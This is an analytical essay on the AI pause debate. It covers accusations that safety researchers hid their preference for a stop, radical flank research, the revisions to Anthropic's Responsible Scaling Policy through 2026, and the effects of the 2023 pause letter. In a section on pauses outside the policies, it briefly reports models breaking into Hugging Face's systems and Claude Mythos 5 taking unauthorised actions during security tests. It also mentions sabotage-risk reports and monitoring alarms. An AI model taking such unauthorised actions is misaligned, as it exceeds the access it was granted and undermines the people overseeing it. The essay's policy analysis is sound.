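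Christiano was a poor example of such concealment. The essay had called his silence the loudest of all, but he published his view of a global pause that same week, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He explained that he had mostly advocated RSPs where the likely alternative was less action. He also thought a pause would have an ambiguous effect on the risk if Western countries stopped large training runs but factories kept making new chips. A commenter who had helped draft Anthropic's testing methods wrote under his post that, if they ran the world, they would not scale up current systems.

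These statements show that some prominent supporters of RSPs were willing to say openly that they preferred a stop. They also partly support Leahy and Alfour, because Christiano and the commenter did hold that preference, and Anthropic's policy had already been public for a month.

Another forum member asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the labs' safety teams believed what the essay attributed to them. If they did not, applying the essay's standard would mean accusing people of dishonesty when they honestly disagreed. The worry was reasonable, since some researchers, such as Nora Belrose, openly opposed any pause.

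One commenter defended the suspicions in the essay with an example from a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but then moved on to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, objected that this was not Altman's worst fear, and Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission. The example is debatable, since Blumenthal had just quoted Altman's view and Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

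The same commenter proposed a narrower duty than Leahy and Alfour had. Under it, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should say so fully when an elected government asks. This duty is easier to defend because it does not require researchers to volunteer their ideal policy whenever they discuss another one.

### Whether silence is a lie

Alfour answered some of his critics in *on lies and liars*. He defined a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. His definition includes omissions and even accidents. He added that honest people can lie consistently if their group has collected convenient answers to every objection, because they will repeat those answers in good faith.

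The definition describes a real problem, but it does not fit the original accusation. The essay had accused people of lying for personal gain, which is different from misleading others by accident or in good faith. The definition also makes the accusation hard to disprove, because if a laboratory researcher sincerely denies wanting a stop, Alfour can reply that she is repeating her group's opinion.

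Some sympathetic readers disliked the accusation but welcomed the essay. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, agreed that people who hide their beliefs make honesty harder for others. But the words "lying" and "cowardice" felt wrong to her, and since moving to Washington she had become more sympathetic to people who work with the government. Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, told Alfour in *epistemic range of motion and lesswrong moderation* that the essay was not the best way to express the point, but that he preferred a clumsy version to none because he had seen nobody else make the point.

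Parts of this dispute are factual. An anonymous survey could show how many supporters of RSPs would have preferred a stop. Researchers could also ask politicians' staff for their opinion of a moratorium, telling only some of them about RSPs first, and compare the answers.

Some evidence about private beliefs emerged in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI thought there was a decent chance that their systems could kill everybody by the end of the decade. *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) reported that several researchers still employed at the two companies agreed. One of them was Evan Hubinger, by then Anthropic's alignment science lead. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his reply that Coxon was correct and that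 Anthropic had no plan yet.

This suggests fear of extinction was common inside the companies by 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2023, when models were much less capable. People can also fear extinction without thinking a stop is the best response. Candour did not convince everyone either. Merchant does not believe AI will exterminate humanity, and he has accused the industry of "doom marketing", or advertising a product's power by calling it dangerous.

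A survey can't settle whether an omission is a lie, or whether people must be honest when honesty does harm. Leahy and Alfour thought researchers should state their beliefs even if doing so increased the chance of doom, though they expected honesty to reduce that chance. Someone who judges a public statement only by its consequences would need evidence about how politicians and the public respond to it.

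### Hubinger's warning

A commenter on Christiano's post wanted people to loudly publicize Christiano's preference for a global pause, because the public would hear "responsible scaling" as a promise that it was safe to continue. Hubinger disagreed. He wanted everyone to be clear about the risks, and he accepted that a sufficiently good pause would solve the problem. But he thought many causes had suffered from "purity-testing", in which scientists must endorse the most extreme policy because it would work in theory. His hypothetical example was requiring every climate scientist to call for the end of capitalism. He argued that even if ending capitalism would stop climate change, campaigning for it would not help.

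His critic replied that researchers can call a policy ideal without campaigning for it. They can write in the same statement that a global pause would solve the problem but that something else is more likely to work in practice. The critic also rejected the comparison with capitalism, arguing that a successful global pause would be the best policy for AI, but a communist revolution would not be the best climate policy even if it succeeded.

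Another commenter pointed out that the general public might miss such a distinction. The critic then settled for asking researchers who agreed with Christiano to include the sentence about a pause in every RSP and every detailed proposal for regulation, so that everyone with real influence on policy would know about it.

This compromise answers most of Hubinger's objection, because nobody has to endorse a policy they consider unworkable. A company would still find the sentence awkward to publish, since it implies that the company's own work should ideally stop. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that earlier measures were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". Such an admission is more useful while lawmakers are still discussing a measure, because they can then ask what would be enough.

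In July 2026, employees of AI companies also combined the two approaches. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for groundwork that would make it possible to slow AI development later. Some signers went further in their own names. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that companies had to coordinate to slow down.

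Zvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that he would have been more explicit about the threat to human existence, but he thought the letter could not have said more without losing signatures. He has also criticised too much caution, complaining in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei wrote about "autonomy" when the danger was that everyone might die. He warned that, after a certain point, "restraint means no one hears what you are saying".

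### Working inside and pressing from outside

The argument about honesty is also about how people gain influence. Activists distinguish the "inside game," working within the institutions they want to change, from the "outside game," pressuring them from elsewhere.

A safety researcher who seeks influence from the inside might join a laboratory or advise a government. She proposes things that her employer or the officials could do now, hoping to earn their trust and be consulted when they make a larger decision. If she starts by demanding a shutdown, they may stop inviting her. But she may keep quiet to protect her access, and the larger decision may never come. Leahy and Alfour thought this had already happened, and noted that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had links to the AI safety community.

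Campaigners who rely on public pressure rather than private lobbying try to make it harder for decision-makers to do nothing. One group that campaigns for a pause reported that a member of the European Parliament agreed with it but said she could not act without public support. More private meetings with her would not have produced that support.

An animal welfare advocate replied to Leahy and Alfour that no social movement would have made progress if it had refused to compromise. Another reader thought AI was different because campaigners were asking people to save their own lives, which should need less diplomacy than asking them to help others. The advocate answered that high stakes do not show which strategy will work. Wide agreement about the danger would favour a more radical demand, but the advocate thought there was much less agreement about AI safety than the climate movement had.

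The disagreement continued after 2023. Two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* against trying to turn public concern about AI into an organised constituency. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejected the idea that the public is like a "wild and crazy god" that experts should be afraid to wake. She also complained that people around her considered it sophisticated to worry about too much regulation, when she thought too little would do far more harm.

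The two strategies can also help each other. A public campaign gives officials a reason to act, and advisers can turn its demand into a law. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay in favour of pausing, repeats this argument from the protest leader Holly Elmore and adds the stronger claim that fringe groups give moderates more room to work.

### The radical flank effect

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme demands, tactics or beliefs than the rest. It may make moderates look reasonable by contrast, or it may discredit the whole movement. Researchers call these the positive and negative radical flank effects.

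Some invented numbers show why the effect matters. Suppose that a modest rule would cut the risk from AI by 30 per cent and has a 40 per cent chance of becoming law. A worldwide halt would cut the risk by 90 per cent but has only a 2 per cent chance. Campaigners who ask only for the modest rule can expect to cut the risk by 0.4 × 30 = 12 per cent. If they ask for both, and the modest rule keeps its 40 per cent chance whenever the halt fails, they can expect a cut of

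0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 0.4 × 30 ≈ 13.6 per cent.

But if asking for a halt discredits them and lowers the modest rule's chance to 30 per cent, the expected cut is only about 10.6 per cent. Asking for the halt breaks even when the modest rule's chance is about 35 per cent, so even a small drop in that chance could make asking a mistake.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about a group whose demands and tactics varied between participants, then about a moderate group that was always described the same way. In the climate change experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged company property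 and threw stones at employees' cars.

The violent tactics raised average support for the moderates from 69.3 to 73.2 points, apparently because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. The extreme demand had no significant effect on support for them. An experiment on animal rights produced much the same result, although the extreme demand made participants identify slightly more with the moderate group.

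This matters for AI because most people who called for a shutdown in 2023 had radical demands but used ordinary tactics, such as essays and podcasts. The experiments provide little evidence that their demand made RSPs look moderate or discredited other researchers, but it may have reduced support for the people who made it. In the animal rights experiment, a group that wanted to end all use of animals for food received average support of 2.5 points, compared with 4.5 for a group that wanted better conditions on farms.

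*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) also measured support for the radical group. In a British experiment with 485 people, a peaceful group that wanted greener food at a university gained support when the other group in the story was violent. In an American experiment with 455 people, about fracking, the peaceful group did not gain support from the contrast with a violent one, but a violent group lost support when the other group was peaceful. This is similar to what Leahy and Alfour complained about, that moderate colleagues made their position look extreme. But the experiments varied only the groups' tactics, and Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that varying demands may not have the same effect.

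Evidence from real campaigns is mixed. Dasch and colleagues cite a study in which a radical campaign against fossil fuels improved the way the media framed the climate debate, and another in which the Green Party lost votes near places where environmentalists had committed sabotage. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes a British survey of 1,415 people during a disruptive campaign by the climate group Just Stop Oil. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. One reader suspected that some respondents only wanted to seem well informed, which would make them more likely to report both awareness and support.

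Experiments may also make the effect look more positive than it is. Simpson and colleagues' participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast, and nobody told them that the groups were really the same, as a movement's opponents often claim. Testori (2026) pointed out in *Do Words Matter* that earlier research had used neutral descriptions of activists, while real coverage is often judgmental. Vice, for example, presented Yudkowsky's TIME essay as a preference for nuclear war.

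There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI, and the movement's tactics are changing. Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that by 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old protester, had spent ten days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. A hunger strike is more drastic than an open letter, but it endangers only the striker, so experiments with stone-throwers are a poor guide to its effect. Researchers could test the question of 2023 more directly by describing an RSP to every participant and Yudkowsky's proposed shutdown to only half of them. They would learn less about politicians and company executives, whose decisions mattered most.

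## Whether companies' commitments to pause held

Backing responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a second-best to a global pause made sense only if companies adopted the policies and kept to them. In its 2023 proposal, METR (then ARC Evals) thought it was realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong RSP within a few months. Outsiders would then criticise the policies, companies would learn by following them, and regulators could draw on that experience.

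### Adoption

The first part came true fairly quickly. Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic later credited its own example and wrote that both rivals had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months. Anthropic's example may not fully explain this, because METR was already consulting several parties about RSPs in September 2023.

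Later in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This was close to the conditional pause METR had proposed, but each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments were voluntary.

Anthropic's policy is the easiest to follow over time, because the company publishes every version and a log of the changes.

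### Anthropic's revisions, 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But the company loosened its rules for testing:

- It would test every six months instead of every three, or whenever effective compute had grown fourfold.
- It dropped the sixfold safety margin between its tests and the danger point, because nobody could confidently calculate the right margin.
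- A model able to survive and copy itself would no longer trigger stronger protections automatically, only more tests and faster preparation.

It also added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, which became the most important one in 2026.

Anthropic admitted that it had not fully kept to the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late and, in some tests, left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are more serious because a test that does not bring out a model's full ability can miss a danger. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal.

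In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level, such as ASL-4, before building models at the level below.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the main promise but narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this, and that the main danger of bioweapons came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the timing was awkward because the change took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first had to meet the standard.

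Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it could not be sure whether its models had crossed the threshold. The protections included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. Critics in 2023 had feared that companies would carry on as before when their tests were unclear, but Anthropic did not do so in this case. However, it was able to put the protections in place, so it never had to choose between keeping its promise and going ahead with its next model.

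### The end of the promise to stop

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed its promise to pause. The first version had said that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if scaling outran its safety procedures, in a passage that PC Gamer quoted when the policy changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

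Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it would campaign for the industry-wide measures, which were more demanding, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

1. **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
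2. **Slow governments.** It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, politicians had given priority to competitiveness and growth.
3. **Protections beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. RAND called it "currently not possible" and expected it to need help from national security agencies.

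The company also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic wrote that it could have kept the old structure by making the higher safety levels easy to satisfy, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. It was right to reject that option. It could also have kept the promise and accepted that it might have to stop, which many readers of the 2023 policy expected it to do.

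The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes them as follows:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or will have one imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon. It will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
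- **Everyone else is careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither applies when the leading companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation people feared most in 2023. By Amodei's account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

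Anthropic listed stronger measures and tied them to what its rivals do, which came close to what Simeon Campos had suggested in 2023. But it dropped its unconditional promise at the same time, and Campos had complained that the promises were already too weak.

| Part of a good RSP | ARC Evals' proposal, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Specific test results that would make further scaling unsafe | Four thresholds, without fixed tests for deciding when a model crosses them |
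| Protections | What a company needs in order to contain a catastrophe | Measures Anthropic plans to take, and stronger ones it recommends to the industry |
| Evaluation | Procedures for catching early warning signs | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis of much riskier models |
| Response | Pause if protections cannot catch up | Delay in the two situations above; otherwise Anthropic decides |
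| Accountability | Outsiders can check compliance, and changes are neither rushed nor hidden | A yearly outside check of procedures, outside review of some Risk Reports, and a public log of changes |

Anthropic's commitment to pause has become much weaker, though the company is more accountable in some ways. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's board and the Trust must also approve any Risk Report that justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that the company's rivals are dangerous too. Anthropic rejected that justification in 2023.

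### The threshold for automated AI research

The most serious test of the new policy came within nine months. Anthropic's models cross the company's threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because AI is doing the research.

This is a higher bar than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, companies normally use three times as much compute each year and also become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one and multiply it by

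9 × 9 = 81.

In July 2026, Anthropic added that the overall rate of progress must double, and that doubling the rate people would have achieved alone is not enough. Suppose that progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3 without AI's help, and that AI brings it back to 9. AI has then doubled the rate people would have achieved alone, but the company has not crossed the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might just continue, whereas it intended the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

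By then the company had been struggling with this threshold for months. In February, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for a clear answer.

METR, which had helped invent RSPs, examined the question as an outside reviewer that autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself and had not seen the confidential evidence, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded from METR's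 published work that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared this filing with the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

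Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the last revision, although a suspicious reader might have expected it to keep redefining the threshold to avoid crossing it. The declaration required less of Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. Under the old policy, the company would have had to put protections in place that kept the risk acceptable, or else stop training. The new policy requires it to pursue its security projects, monitor its own research, and publish reports with outside review, but requires a delay only in the two situations described above.

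Outside review has limits too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe important redactions, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

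### Pauses outside the policies

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, but apparently not because a test had crossed a limit in one of their policies. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

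Both companies paused after something had already gone wrong, whereas RSPs were supposed to make them stop beforehand. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. OpenAI did introduce one small conditional pause. The system pauses automatically if monitoring tools raise an alarm about a model's behaviour and staff cannot resolve it within 30 minutes.

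Anthropic's next delay was closer to the original idea of a pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment work. He said no security incident had prompted the decision and the company would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

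In ARC Evals' bioweapons example, poor security was the standard reason for stopping, so this delay resembles what an RSP was meant to produce. But Amodei presented it as voluntary, and six weeks is only about a quarter of the pause FLI requested in 2023.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thought this absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he imagined six more generations of models once AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, less than half the length of the pause FLI called for.

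### From policies to laws

In 2023, Evan Hubinger hoped governments would turn companies' promises to stop into law. Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary policies helped inform early AI rules, and cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. All three call for developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These frameworks clearly resemble an RSP, but Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit for the rules.

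California's law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This makes their promises more reliable, but it may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document and calls its RSP voluntary.

The European code comes closer to what Hubinger wanted. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. But signing is optional, and the companies make the first judgement of those risks themselves.

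Progress was slower in Washington. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction there, and none of the federal bills on frontier AI had become law by early December. In November, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, which RSPs already contain in some form, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself. OpenAI had also argued in June that governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). METR had expected from the beginning that voluntary commitments would be insufficient, and on this point it was right.

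### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the work on the 2026 version of its policy. He took significant responsibility for the change, which he had been urging for about a year. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause even if others did not, and that this was the company's fault.

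One critic on LessWrong rejected this defence. The critic wrote that no Anthropic employee they had talked to had said the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones. At most, employees had said that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more. The critic called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The first version of the policy supports the critic, because its exception for emergencies did not cover ordinary competition.

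In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Other companies' commitments could weaken too, since rivals have less reason to bind themselves if the company best known for its caution will not.

Defenders of the policy can reply that it changed what Anthropic did even though it never forced a pause. The company says the old version pushed it to build better classifiers, and some of its looser public goals have also worked. Anthropic aimed to build a system by January 2027 that was as good at finding ways around its bioweapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished the system in October 2026. But Anthropic grades itself on these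 goals, and a company can meet manageable targets while avoiding those that would require it to stop.

Amodei still defends the "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices spread to its rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, a harm that outweighs the benefit if even the best company's precautions are far from adequate. The spread of safety frameworks supports Amodei, but the frameworks are much less useful if companies approaching the most dangerous thresholds withdraw their promise to stop.

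Anthropic removed its promise to stop because it feared that a careful company would lose its influence if it stopped alone, though this had not happened to it. Its six-week delay is a first, small test of whether it would. If Anthropic is still among the leaders afterwards, it will be harder to argue that it could not have promised to stop for at least six weeks.

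## Whether the letter helped or harmed later efforts

No laboratory paused because of the letter, so it could only have made a difference through politics and public opinion. FLI believes the letter started a worldwide debate and moved governments to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the letter in 2023, had decided by 2025 that it did harm.

In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Max Tegmark told Albergotti that many people had been anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers", and that his main goal was to make them feel safe asking whether to slow down. Axios largely agreed, reporting that FLI had failed to get a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

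In October 2025, while supporting FLI's new Statement on Superintelligence, Mowshowitz disclosed that he had declined to sign the 2023 letter, and wrote that he had been wrong to be happy about the letter. He thought it had weakened the extinction statement, which he considered much better. He also complained that people had used the letter for years to attack anyone who warned that future AI might be dangerous, by claiming that the person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which he said was usually false.

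Reid Hoffman had made a related complaint within six months of the letter. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. Hoffman had an interest in the matter as a co-founder of the AI start-up Inflection AI. But FLI had asked for something that only developers or governments could grant, so annoying the developers hurt its chances of getting a pause.

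### What governments did

FLI's evidence is mostly a list of events that followed the letter. It cited the hearings and White House meetings of 2023, and Aguirre later added President Biden's executive order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British summit, and the European Union's AI Act, which he thought was perhaps the most significant.

This is poor evidence that the letter caused any of them. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the extinction statement also came out within six months of one another, so politicians had several new reasons to think about AI. FLI does not name any hearing, meeting or legal clause that resulted from its letter.

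The measures also fell well short of what FLI had asked for. Aguirre conceded in 2024 that the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned". In 2023 he had called the safety commitments that companies made at the White House "not nearly up to the task", and had hoped American legislation would pass in 2024. More than two years later, Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI.

Tegmark's version of the claim is easier to believe. A senator who might have felt foolish asking about human extinction in 2022 could point to the famous scientists who signed the letter in 2023. But from May onwards, the senator could also point to the extinction statement.

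### Public opinion

Tegmark also told Albergotti that opinion polls had changed since the letter. The best long-running polling on this comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It rose to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since.

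The timing fits FLI's account, but Pew asks this question only once a year, and the arrival of chatbots that millions of people could try would explain the jump just as well. Although the total then held steady, concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026, long after the letter had left the news.

Other comparisons between polls from before and after March 2023 are less reliable. In January, Monmouth University found that 55 per cent of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In April, the research group Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and estimated 70 per cent. This 15-point difference is weak evidence that anybody changed their mind after the letter, because the same two pollsters differed by 39 points on another question. Monmouth found that only 9 per cent of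 people expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities estimated 48 per cent. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made it sound more threatening.

The polling company YouGov came closest to testing the letter itself. In April 2023 it asked 1,000 Americans whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and randomly gave each of them one of three wordings:

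- With no mention of the letter, 57 per cent supported a pause.
- When the question said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for one, 61 per cent did.
- When it also said that critics thought the letter overstated the risks, 60 per cent did.

If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 333 people, and the margin of error on the four-point difference is more than seven points. Hearing about the letter or from its critics therefore made little or no difference. YouGov got a similar result on extinction. In an earlier poll, it described the fears raised in the letter before asking whether people were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 46 per cent were. In the second poll, it asked about extinction before mentioning a pause, and 46 per cent were again concerned.

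Both tests are limited because many participants had presumably already seen the letter in the news. For them, YouGov was measuring the effect of a reminder.

Later polls give no sign that the public turned against slowing down. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports answers from 2023 about the pace of AI, and Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers a survey from the summer of 2025. YouGov asked about the pace again in July 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the latest figures, from a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

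| Date | Source | Question | Pause, or "too fast" | No pause, or "too slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Six-month pause, letter not mentioned | 57% | 22% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Pause, with a short argument from each side | 51% | 25% |
| 2023 | *Public opinion on AI safety* | Pace of development | 49% | 2% |
| July–August 2025 | Verasight | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger | 67% | 16% |
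| July 2026 | YouGov | Pace of development | 63% | 2% |
| September 2026 | Labow | Pace of development | 64% | 8% |

The pollsters used different questions and samples, so small differences between the rows mean little. Polls for campaigning organisations have produced similar figures. In the first survey for the AI Policy Institute, in 2023, 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven.

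This support is broad, but it was not very deep in 2023. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 per cent of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and only 4 per cent considered it the most likely cause of human extinction. A September 2026 poll found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

A gap has also appeared between Democrats and Republicans in their views on AI. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no clear difference between them in support for a pause. In Labow's figures, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown is a more likely cause of this gap than the 2023 letter.

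These polls are evidence against the idea that the letter put ordinary people off. They are much less relevant to Mowshowitz's complaint, which was about how people argue over AI policy, because officials and engineers can sneer at the letter without affecting a national poll.

### The effect on the extinction statement

Even if the letter weakened the extinction statement, it did not deter prominent signatories. The heads of the three leading laboratories signed the statement, although none of them had agreed to pause. Ursula von der Leyen also quoted it when she raised the risk of extinction in her annual address that September.

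The letter could still have done damage later. Opponents who remember it can treat everyone who signed the statement as someone who wanted to stop AI in 2023. That would make it harder for somebody like Mowshowitz to be heard on the danger alone.

The letter could equally have helped the statement. A researcher who had seen Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell withstand the press coverage in March had less to fear from signing something milder in May. The statement may also have looked moderate beside a demand to stop, a positive radical flank effect, though the experiments on climate and animal rights found no significant effect of that kind from extreme demands. The order of events fits both explanations, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the letter.

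### The letter in opponents' arguments

Mowshowitz was right that opponents use the letter against later efforts. In June 2026, Anthropic argued for creating a way to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development so that society and alignment research could keep up. Three days later, the Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes a pause, replied with *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). The reply begins with the 2023 letter, remarks that "humans are still around", and treats Anthropic's proposal as the old one with more reasonable arguments. But Anthropic had asked for the ability to pause, which might never be used.

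But IGP's main objections to Anthropic's proposal do not depend on FLI's letter. IGP argued that a moratorium would need the agreement of every government and every firm in the computer industry, that each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and that nobody could force a powerful country to comply. It also thought that a working pause would require surveillance of computing worldwide.

Opponents have also exaggerated narrower requests. In 2025, FLI asked only for a prohibition on superintelligence, but Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called its statement a "Stop AI" letter. Without the 2023 letter, people who wanted to mock AI safety would still have had Yudkowsky's TIME essay, which endorsed airstrikes on rogue data centers and is much easier to ridicule.

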